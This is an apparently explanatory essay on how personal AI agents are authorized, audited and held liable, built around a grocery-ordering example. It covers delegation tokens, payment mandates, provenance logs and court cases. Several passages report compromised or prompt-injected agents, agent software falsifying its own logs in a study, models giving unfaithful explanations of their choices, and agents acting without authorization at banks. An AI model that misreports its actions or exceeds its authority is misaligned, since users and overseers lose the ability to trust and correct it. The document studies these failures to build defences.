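| Agent | Reference to the agent's ID token | The sender is this agent |
| Permitted action | Place one grocery order at this supermarket, for delivery to Sam's home | The agent isn't trying to do anything else, such as change the stored card |
| Spending limit | 60 euros | The total is no higher |
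| Expiry | 19:00 today | The time hasn't passed |
| Withdrawal | A web address that lists cancelled tokens | Sam hasn't cancelled this one |
| Signature | Sam's digital signature | Nobody has changed the token |

Only one of Sam's three rules belongs in this token. If the token included the rule against sharing his glucose readings, the supermarket would learn that he has some, and the rule allowing the agent to mention his shellfish allergy would reveal the allergy. His own policy engine should apply those two rules.

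The supermarket can enforce a limit on one order, but not on everything Sam spends that evening. If he gave his agent similar tokens for three shops, it could place a 45-euro order at each, and each order would be within its token's limit. Only someone who sees all the payments, such as his bank, could enforce a limit on the total.

Expiry and withdrawal have different weaknesses. An expiry time needs no further communication, but if Sam changes his mind at 17:00, the agent can still use the token for two hours. A list of cancelled tokens solves this if the supermarket checks it before accepting the order. However, whoever runs the list may learn from each check where Sam's agent is shopping. Withdrawal also can't undo an order that the supermarket has already delivered.

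Revocation is particularly useful after an attack. AIP, an individual proposal published through the IETF (2026) without its endorsement, would let users revoke a compromised agent immediately. This would shorten the time an attacker has to exploit a prompt injection, though it wouldn't prevent the injection itself.

### What can websites use now?

The Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", is a simpler system for delegating access. Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, announced it on 6 October 2026, with partners including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) describes the first draft, in which the agent reads a file on a company's site that lists the ways to connect. The agent can check stock without signing in. If a task needs an account, the user can sign in on the company's own page and choose between read-only and write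 access.

This is much better than sharing a password, because the company can tell that an agent is acting and whose account it is using. But a permission like "write access" can't set a limit of 60 euros. Version 1.0 appeared by mid-November, but signed approvals and payments tied to them were still only planned.

*Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reports that every Shopify shop publishes the file automatically. Meta's agent, Muse, looks for the file first on every site it visits. However, a check of three Shopify shops on 17 November found files written for version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent that supported only 1.0 couldn't have used them.

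### Payment mandates

Payments need stronger evidence, because Sam, the supermarket and his bank may later disagree about what he authorized. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which provides this evidence through mandates, signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay for. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types. A checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy the items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Each can be "open", which sets limits for a future purchase, or "closed", which covers a specific basket.

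If Sam is present, he approves the final basket himself. If he wants the agent to use its 60-euro allowance without him, the steps are:

1. The agent drafts open mandates that allow it to buy groceries from this supermarket today for up to 60 euros. They include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
2. Sam reads and approves the limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls rather than a language model.
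3. The agent fills a basket, and the supermarket sends back a signed checkout with a total of 45 euros.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this checkout. They include its hash, a short code that would no longer match if anybody changed the basket.
5. The company that supplies Sam's payment details checks the payment mandate against his limits. If everything matches, it gives the agent a credential for this payment.
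6. The supermarket checks the checkout mandate and starts the payment. It and its payment processor then send signed receipts.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code must run every check. A misled agent could ask for a limit of 450 euros, but Sam would see that figure on the trusted surface. If the basket came to 66 euros, the check in step 5 would fail. The mandates can't show that the agent chose a good curry paste, or that Sam read the limits before approving them.

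The protection against repeated orders is less convincing. An agent may present another open mandate only if it has a receipt showing that the previous one failed, which should prevent a second 45-euro order. But the agent itself has to follow this rule, and a compromised agent might ignore it. The company that supplies the payment details should therefore also accept each open mandate only once.

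AP2 isn't a finished standard either. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced AP2's transfer to the industry association that developed passkeys, a replacement for passwords. Under plans the FIDO Alliance (2026) described on 28 April, a working group with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI deals with how users delegate actions to agents. Another, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, deals with payments. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google to let users authorize and control what agents do for them. On 28 July, Lumar's *AP2* (2026) still rated the protocol's adoption as "early pilots".

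The card industry is also working on other schemes. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what the consumer authorized. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are trying to make their protocols work together. PYMNTS predicts in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) that no single protocol will win, so a supermarket may have to accept several kinds of proof.

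### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose Sam's agent asks a specialist agent to find and order the curry paste. The supermarket now has to trace the specialist's authority back to Sam. The basic rule is that an agent can't pass on more authority than it has. If *A*₁ is the set of actions that Sam allows his agent and *A*₂ is the set that it allows the specialist, then:

*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁

The specialist's token also mustn't outlast the agent's, and cancelling the agent's token should cancel both.

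Spending limits need an additional rule because they add up. If Sam's agent gave three specialists a limit of 60 euros each, none of them would have more authority than the agent, but together they could spend 180 euros. The limits the agent gives out, plus anything it spends itself, must total no more than 60 euros.

Agents from different organizations may also describe permissions differently. South and colleagues suggest that the agent receiving a request translate the limits on its access into its own system's terms and send them back for approval. In their example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it understands this as read-only access to the amounts and vendor names in the 2025 transactions. The user or the first agent approves this, and the system records it. The second organization still has to enforce the limits,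 and South and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail to.

The current version of AP2 doesn't cover delegation between agents, and neither does Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major give the example of an agent that works through a remote browser, as ChatGPT can. Both the agent and the browser sign the request. The website can verify that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act for it.

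Sometimes the chain must start with someone other than the user. In the 2001 story, Lucy's agent asks the doctor's agent about her mother's treatment. A token from Lucy would show that the agent acts for her, but the doctor's agent would also need evidence that Lucy's mother lets her see the record. Jane's allergy raises the same problem.

### Would a blockchain help?

Most of these designs rely on an organization that both sides trust, such as an identity provider. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain and no single party can secretly change. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a blockchain could let organizations with no common identity provider check the same identities and permissions, though it can't determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct. There is little evidence from practice yet. *Toward Web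 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of 13 standards for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain were final, and found few projects using ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents' identities and reputations. A blockchain would probably add little to Sam's order, because he and the supermarket already rely on the same card network. It could also harm his privacy if it left a permanent public record of his agent's permissions.

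### The cost of identification

Identification may make it easier for companies to track Sam, charge him more or shut his agent out. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, warns that anyone who sees agents' sessions across many businesses can use them for price discrimination and targeted advertising. South and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their design, where an identity provider could follow an agent from site to site.

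The usual reply is that a proof can be limited to what a website needs to know. With verifiable credentials, a W3C standard that South and colleagues discuss as an alternative, Sam could hold signed statements about himself and show each site only the relevant ones. A wine shop could learn that he is an adult without learning his name. He also wouldn't need to involve his identity provider every time. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents name their software but describe their user as "anonymous", and use a token to access the user's subscriptions.

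This works well against tracking while Sam's agent compares prices, because a shop doesn't need to know who is looking. It helps less when he orders groceries, because the supermarket needs his address anyway. It could still prevent his identity provider from learning about the order.

Selective disclosure can also help prevent shops from using a customer's spending limit to sell them more. The delegation token in the table shows the supermarket that Sam's agent may spend 60 euros, which gives the supermarket a reason to try to raise the total of a 45-euro basket. AP2 can avoid this by putting the limit in the payment mandate, which is checked by the payment companies rather than the shop.

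But hiding Sam's name doesn't hide which software he uses. Allouah and colleagues found that the "Overall Pick" label influenced some models much more than others, so a shop that recognizes an agent could choose the tactics that work best on its model. Leaving requests unsigned may not help much, because websites can already recognize some agents by their headers.

The risk that shops will shut agents out is harder to remove. Anyone can publish a key for Web Bot Auth, but a shop may decide to admit only agents from a few large companies. This would particularly hurt the user-controlled agents that Kapoor and colleagues want. If Sam ran his own agent with its own key, shops could use the key to track him, and if the agent didn't sign its requests, shops might block it. A non-profit could sign requests for many such agents, which would make individual users harder to tell apart, but shops would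 still have to accept its signature.

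## How can an agent's actions be traced and explained afterwards?

Suppose Sam finds a 72-euro grocery order on his card statement. Under his rules, the agent needs his approval to spend more than 60 euros. The agent provider's log contains a confirmation from Friday at 17:40, but Sam denies giving it. A record that could settle the dispute would have to answer four questions:

- What did the agent do? This includes the items, the shop, the time and the total.
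- Which data did it use, and what did it disclose?
- Under which authority did it act? This depends on the version of Sam's rules in force on Friday and on whether he approved the order.
- Why did the rules allow the payment, and why did the agent choose these products?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, actions, results and reasoning, including rejected plans, and give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Ibáñez and colleagues recall a similar idea from before language models, an "Oh yeah?" button that Berners-Lee and Fischetti imagined in the browser to explain why a page deserved trust. Popular browsers never adopted it.

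### The history of one order

Provenance is a record of where something came from and who was involved. In 2013, W3C published PROV, a standard model for provenance. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains the model's three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a basket or an order. An activity, such as a checkout, happens over time and uses or creates entities. An agent is anyone or anything with some responsibility for an activity, so the term covers Sam and the provider as well as the software.

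PROV links these from the present back to the past. For Sam's order, the main links would be:

| From | PROV relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Order | was generated by | Checkout |
| Checkout | used | Basket, address, guest's allergy, confirmation |
| Basket | was derived from | Recipe and product pages |
| Checkout | was associated with | Sam's agent |
| Sam's agent | acted on behalf of | Sam |
| Confirmation | was attributed to | Sam |

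PROV can also record the times of these events and the plan that the software followed, which would include Sam's rules. In Gil and Miles's example, a blogger spots an apparent error in a newspaper's chart and traces the chart back to the man who compiled it and the company he worked for. Sam could trace a wrong curry paste back to a product page in the same way.

PROV predates language-model agents, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what PROV lacks for tracing them, such as a way to record which text influenced the details of an action. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV to cover prompts, responses and decisions. The records must also connect across organizations, because the provider, supermarket and payment company each see only part of the order. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose passing shared audit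 information with each request, so that an auditor can link what the user wanted and authorized to what the agents did.

Sam disputes only the last row of the table. PROV can express that he confirmed the order even if he did not, so that row's value as evidence depends on who wrote it.

### Can the provider's log settle the dispute?

Providers can make a log tamper-evident, which means that others can detect later changes. A common method is a hash chain, in which each entry gets a short code computed from its content and the previous entry's code:

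*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the entry, *h*ᵢ is its code and H is the function that computes it. If the provider changes entry 12 from "no reply" to "confirmed", the code for entry 12 changes, and so does every later code. Anyone who kept a copy of the code for entry 20 will notice. But if only the provider has a copy, it can recompute the whole chain. Signing the log doesn't prevent this, because the provider could sign the new version too.

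A hash chain also can't reveal an entry that was false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this by making a coding agent's software falsify its own log. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

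Logs can be incomplete even when nobody is being dishonest. The logs of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left out some of the model's actions in 19 of 28 unmodified runs, because the agent's software rejected certain replies from the model and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

Careful reading often misses alterations to a log. Dai and colleagues made one careful alteration to each of 115 logs. The AI model that was best at telling the versions apart flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. Comparing logs with a separate record of the messages to and from the agent's model worked far better. In another set of runs, this method detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

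The provider's log is therefore weak evidence if Sam wants to show that the provider is at fault, because the provider controls what goes into it and benefits if it contains a confirmation. Entries that harm the provider are more credible, because the provider had no reason to invent them. An entry showing that the agent paid at 17:38, two minutes before the supposed confirmation, would help Sam a lot.

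### A second record

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) works through a similar dispute with invented records. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation, and the mail system shows that the email was delivered. But the server that issues approvals has no record of one for this email. If the server's records are complete, the email broke the firm's policy, because a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not an approval from the server. The user may still have wanted to send it.

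Suppose the company that supplies Sam's payment details keeps a list of his signed approvals, as it could under AP2. The method used by Zhao and colleagues would then give these results:

| Provider's log | Payment company's list | Did the order have a valid approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation at 17:40 | Approval for this 72-euro basket | Yes |
| Confirmation at 17:40 | Complete, but no approval for this basket | No |
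| Confirmation at 17:40 | Lost for that evening | Undecidable |

In the third case, Zhao and colleagues would report which record is missing rather than treat the gap as a violation. A signed approval can also be evidence against Sam if he approved the order and forgot.

A provider may make a broader claim, such as "our agent always asks before it exceeds a spending limit". Zhao and colleagues prove that the provider's own records can't establish such a claim if the provider can leave actions out. Any log in which every order has an approval could also have come from a history with one more order that was neither approved nor recorded. Refuting the claim is easier because it takes only one unapproved order.

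Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that every service an agent uses should keep a second record. In this design, called Sello, the supermarket would:

1. check the agent's authorization token, which includes Sam's public encryption key;
2. write a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the request and the response;
3. encrypt the receipt so that only Sam can read it, and sign it with the supermarket's own key;
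4. publish it in a public log that independent witnesses countersign.

Sam can later find his receipts and compare them with the provider's log. The provider can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the supermarket's key.

Sello has limits, most of which Figuera acknowledges. A supermarket could collude with the provider, and shops currently have little reason to issue receipts. If Sam loses his private key, he can't read his old receipts. The supermarket also has a stake in this dispute, because it wants to keep the 72 euros. Its receipt would be good evidence that the agent placed the order, but nobody disputes that. Showing whether Sam approved it requires a record from another source. It would probably be best for each party to record what it directly observes, and for Sam to keep copies that the others have signed.

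EU law doesn't require this arrangement. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, and the duty applies to the first group of such systems from 2 December 2027. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. An agent that orders groceries probably isn't a high-risk system anyway.

### Why did the rules allow the payment?

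If a policy engine checked the order, it can save a trace of the check:

- The total is 72 euros, so the permission to spend up to 60 euros doesn't apply.
- Larger payments require a signed approval for the same basket.
- Approval 481 matches this basket.
- Result: allowed.

The trace gives the actual reason the payment went through, because the engine's output depended only on these rules and facts. Anyone who has them can repeat the check and get the same result. The facts can still be wrong. If "approval 481" is just an entry the agent wrote, the trace is no more reliable than the agent's log.

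The engine should save the trace before it lets the payment proceed, since a crash could otherwise leave Sam with an order and no explanation for it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies how to store such decisions durably and the overhead of doing so.

Sam would also need a way to search these records. TAPAI (2025), a workshop on personal knowledge graphs and agents, included a talk by Mayank Kejriwal on auditing agents with Semantic Web methods, but no paper on it seems to have followed. The closest published work is Aryan and Ekaputra's *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, from the workshop's second edition. It describes a small prototype that stores a coding agent's actions, files and policy decisions in one graph based on PROV. Prepared queries show why something happened or didn't happen, and what it affected. Sam could use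 similar queries to find out why the agent refused a substitution or which shops learned of the allergy. Because the agent supplies the events itself, a graph like this makes a log easier to search but not more trustworthy.

*AudAgent* (2025) checks an agent's handling of data against a privacy policy while the agent runs. It uses an ontology to match specific data to the policy's broader terms, so it could classify a glucose reading as health data.

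### Why did the agent choose that curry paste?

The trace can't show why the agent bought a 7-euro paste instead of a 4-euro one, because the rules allowed both. Sam can ask the agent, and its language model might answer that the 7-euro paste has better ingredients. An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that led to the choice. The model's answer would be unfaithful if it had picked the paste because of its "Overall Pick" label.

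Researchers test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Chen and others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only about 28.6% of their final answers. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

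Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied choices closer to shopping. Models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave each attribute from its earlier choices. An attribute's contribution to a new choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two options. For example, if safety has a weight of 1.2 and the chosen drug is one level safer, safety contributes 1.2. If efficacy has a weight of 0.5 and the drug is two levels more effective, efficacy contributes 1.0, so safety is the main driver.

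These weights correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute a model named as most important matched the estimated driver only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the estimates. The models were also small, and the best of them, GPT-5-mini, matched in 62% to 85% of cases, depending on the topic and how much it reasoned first.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got more encouraging results with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other models then predicted its decision in a similar case, with and without the explanation. If *A*₀ is their accuracy without it and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the gain is:

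(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

An improvement from 70% to 79%, for example, counts as a 30% gain because it removes 30% of the errors. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even when those models were stronger. This is evidence against the argument in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that models have no access to the processes behind their answers.

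However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

A model's explanation is therefore useful evidence about its choice, but not proof. Reasoning the model wrote before choosing may be more informative than an answer it gives Sam a week later. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that such reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task, but that models often keep writing it after settling on an answer.

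A better test is to repeat the choice with and without the label. If the agent picks the expensive paste in 18 of 20 runs with the label and 3 of 20 without it, the label mattered, whatever explanation the model gave. The test requires a saved copy of the page and access to the same version of the model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes recording changes throughout a model's life, which would at least identify the version.

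### Keeping records without exposing Jane

A record that could answer all these questions might contain Sam's address, his glucose limit, screenshots of unrelated messages, and the allergy of Jane, who never agreed to be included. Irene Celino described a similar problem in the seminar report by Domingue and colleagues, where the digital diaries that some therapy patients keep for their therapists mention other people. Removing the identifying details may also remove context that a reader needs.

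The simplest remedy is to record less. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second record contain only the fields needed for the check, with limits on who may see it and for how long. Settling the dispute over the 72 euros requires the basket, the total and the approval, but not the allergy. The allergy would matter in a dispute over shrimp paste, which could be settled without Jane's name.

Sello stores hashes of the request and the response instead of their content. If a dispute arises, Sam can produce his own copy and show that it matches the hashes. A hash alone doesn't hide a short entry like "shellfish allergy", because anyone could hash a list of common allergies and look for a match. Sello prevents this by encrypting the receipt. But the unencrypted part still identifies the shop's key and the agent's token, so an observer could see that the same token was used at a supermarket and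 a pharmacy. Using a new token for each order would make the orders harder to link.

If the log contains only the hash of the allergy record, Sam can also delete the record itself without breaking the chain. But then nobody can prove what the agent told the supermarket, and if the curry had made Jane ill, the record might have been her best evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the record, without Jane's name, until the deadline for complaints about the order has passed.

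## Who answers when an agent causes harm?

Suppose Sam's agent sets the curry recipe to 40 servings instead of two. The basket comes to 900 euros instead of 45, the provider's software fails to apply his 60-euro limit, and the agent pays. Good records can show how this happened, but somebody still has to bear the loss. It could be Sam, the agent provider, the model developer, the supermarket or Sam's bank.

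### Why can't Sam sue the agent?

A court can only order a legal person to pay, meaning a human being or an organization, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, make contracts and appear in court. Software is not a legal person. Legislators could change that, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons". The Commission never proposed it. Electronic personhood would have done little for Sam, because any money the agent had would probably have come from a company he could have sued directly.

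Companies have occasionally tried to blame their software. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in 2024 and made Air Canada pay. A supermarket would probably have to answer for its own chatbot as well. Responsibility for a user-side agent is harder to assign, because several companies contribute to it and Sam may have a contract with only some of them.

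| Party | How Sam could reach it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Their contract, consumer law or negligence | Its terms may limit what it has to pay |
| Model developer | Negligence or product liability | He may have no contract with it, and he must trace the mistake to the model |
| Supermarket | The contract of sale | It delivered what the agent ordered |
| Bank | The law on payments | He gave the agent access to his account |

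In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) considers the gaps in liability especially serious for model developers. Sam is much easier to hold liable, since the supermarket and the bank can both argue that his agent's actions were his own.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case is about access to a website rather than lost money. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon tried to block the assistant, sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

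Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in Northern California, granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026 that barred Perplexity's agents from the protected areas of Amazon's store (Law360, *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com*, 2026). Chesney found the question close, but thought Amazon would probably win because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission. The injunction never took effect because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended it during the appeal, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

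At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might, in effect, be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. According to Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

The court ruled for Perplexity on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out step by step:

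1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's. The court also rejected the argument that Perplexity uses the assistant as a tool to enter Amazon's computers. It held that the user enters them, with the assistant's help. The assistant itself could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA applies to persons, and the court considered the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

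Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The judges distinguished the two cases mainly because Comet's users reach Amazon through their own computers. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, so Amazon's interpretation could have exposed shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. The claim under California law failed for the same reason as the federal one.

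On 10 September, the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's August opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". The case has returned to the district court.

### What did the ruling leave undecided?

The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They also wrote that they had not considered whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, such as tort claims (claims for wrongful harm). So the ruling wouldn't prevent Sam from suing his provider for negligence over the 900 euros.

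The answer also depends on where the browser runs. With ChatGPT's cloud browser, a machine operated for the provider contacts the shop directly, so a court could decide that the provider does "access" the shop. WSGR Data Advisor therefore advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. This distinction may be a sensible way to interpret a law against hacking, but it would be a strange way to allocate losses, because Sam gives the same instruction and the provider designs the agent wherever the browser runs.

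Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, as the court noted in a footnote. This could put users at risk instead. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers. He also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. Software companies can therefore sometimes be liable for what customers do with their software. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider helps its users, but he doesn't expect a clear line for when the provider becomes responsible.

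Amazon can keep agents out without winning the lawsuit. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that Amazon has blocked purchases through Meta's agent, Muse.

### The banks close their doors

American banks moved quickly to restrict outside agents after Muse launched in September 2026. JPMorgan Chase said in October that it would block them from its clients' accounts until it had built tools to protect clients. Bank of America restricted agents while it worked out who would be liable for payments they authorize, and said a human should approve money leaving an account. Citi barred outside agents from logging in or making transactions, but still let customers give some services read-only access to their data. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the country's biggest banks turned away agents using a customer's login.

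*Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reports that banks had already seen agents act without authorization. The banks also had a financial reason to worry, because an agent could move a customer's idle money to an account that pays more interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn nothing, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings. Regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions on agents, so the safety concern is probably genuine. Still, a bank worried only about mistakes could have allowed small payments to familiar shops.

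In November, several banks also changed who pays if an agent gets in anyway. Citi (2026) added a section on AI agents to its online user agreement. It cautions customers against using outside agents at all, and for those who do:

- Citi treats everything the agent does as authorized by the customer, even if it contradicts the customer's instructions.
- The same applies if the agent leaks the login details and somebody else uses them.
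- The customer is responsible for the agent's misunderstandings, and for actions beyond the authority it was given, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law".
- Citi has no obligation to investigate whether an action was valid.

PNC and Citizens also hold customers liable for what agents do with their accounts, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026). Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) is milder. From 24 November, the bank "may" treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer.

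The banks' best argument is that they never see what a customer told the agent. If Citi receives a valid login and an instruction to pay 900 euros, it can't know that Sam wanted food for two. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, thinks AI developers should be responsible for such accidents. PNC's terms don't achieve this, because the customer takes the loss first and then has to try to recover it from a technology company.

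### Can a bank decide this by contract?

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers against unauthorized transfers from their bank accounts. Consumers can't waive these rights by agreeing to a bank's terms. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

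A customer whose card or password is stolen loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and at most $500 if they tell it later. If they don't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, there may be no limit on their losses from later transfers. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card, according to the official commentary on Regulation E.

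However, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to make transfers. According to the commentary, this holds even when that person exceeds their authority. If Sam lends a friend his card to buy milk and the friend buys a television, Sam has to pay.

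The rule refers to a "person", so it isn't obvious how it applies to software. If the agent is merely Sam's tool, as the Ninth Circuit held under a different law, then Sam made the payment himself and it was authorized. If the provider made the payment, the exception applies because Sam gave the provider his password. He probably bears the 900-euro loss either way. A delegation token with a 60-euro limit would give him a better argument, because he would never have handed over full access and the bank could have seen the limit.

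The next table compares Citi's terms with the most likely reading of Regulation E.

| What happened | Citi's terms | Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood its user | Customer pays | Customer probably pays |
| The agent exceeded its limit | Customer pays, unless the law provides otherwise | Customer probably pays |
| The agent made a payment after the customer told the bank to stop accepting it | No specific rule | Bank probably pays |
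| A thief used a password that the agent leaked | Customer pays | Bank pays most of it if the customer reports promptly |

For ordinary mistakes, then, the new terms may not change much. They go furthest beyond Regulation E on leaked passwords, because Sam never gave his password to the thief. The leak clause omits the words "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", which appear only in the later sentence about the agent's errors. A customer who reads the leak clause might wrongly conclude that complaining is pointless.

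The clause about investigations has a similar problem, because Citi can't use it to remove two legal duties. When a consumer reports an unauthorized transfer in time, Regulation E requires the bank to investigate, and the Act makes the bank prove that the transfer was authorized.

Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (8 December 2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers.

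Sam's own bank is presumably in Europe, since he pays in euros. EU law also makes banks refund unauthorized payments, and it normally caps the customer's share at 50 euros if a thief used a stolen card or password. The cap doesn't apply if the customer was grossly negligent, and a bank could argue that giving an agent a password is gross negligence.

### Has Sam really bought dinner for 40?

If the bank won't refund Sam, he might try to cancel the purchase. In nearly every US state, this would involve the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can initiate actions or respond without a person's review. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew the terms.

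In their official comments, the drafters described these programs as tools, whose users are generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

UETA does have a rule about mistakes, but it protects people who are dealing with somebody else's program. Suppose Sam types "40" himself at the supermarket's automated checkout. He can escape the order if all of these are true:

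- The checkout gave him no chance to prevent or correct the mistake.
- He told the supermarket promptly after noticing it.
- He took reasonable steps to return the food.
- He hasn't used the food or benefited from it.

Most checkouts show a summary before payment, so the first condition usually isn't met. The rule covers errors made by an "individual", so it fits even less well if the agent types "40". Sam could argue that his tool's error is his own, but the agent also saw the summary, so the first condition would probably still not be met.

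That leaves the ordinary law of mistake. American courts sometimes release people from a contract because of a serious mistake on their side, for example if the other side had reason to know about it. A supermarket that gets a 45-euro order from Sam every week and then gets one for 900 euros arguably has reason to know that the larger order is a mistake.

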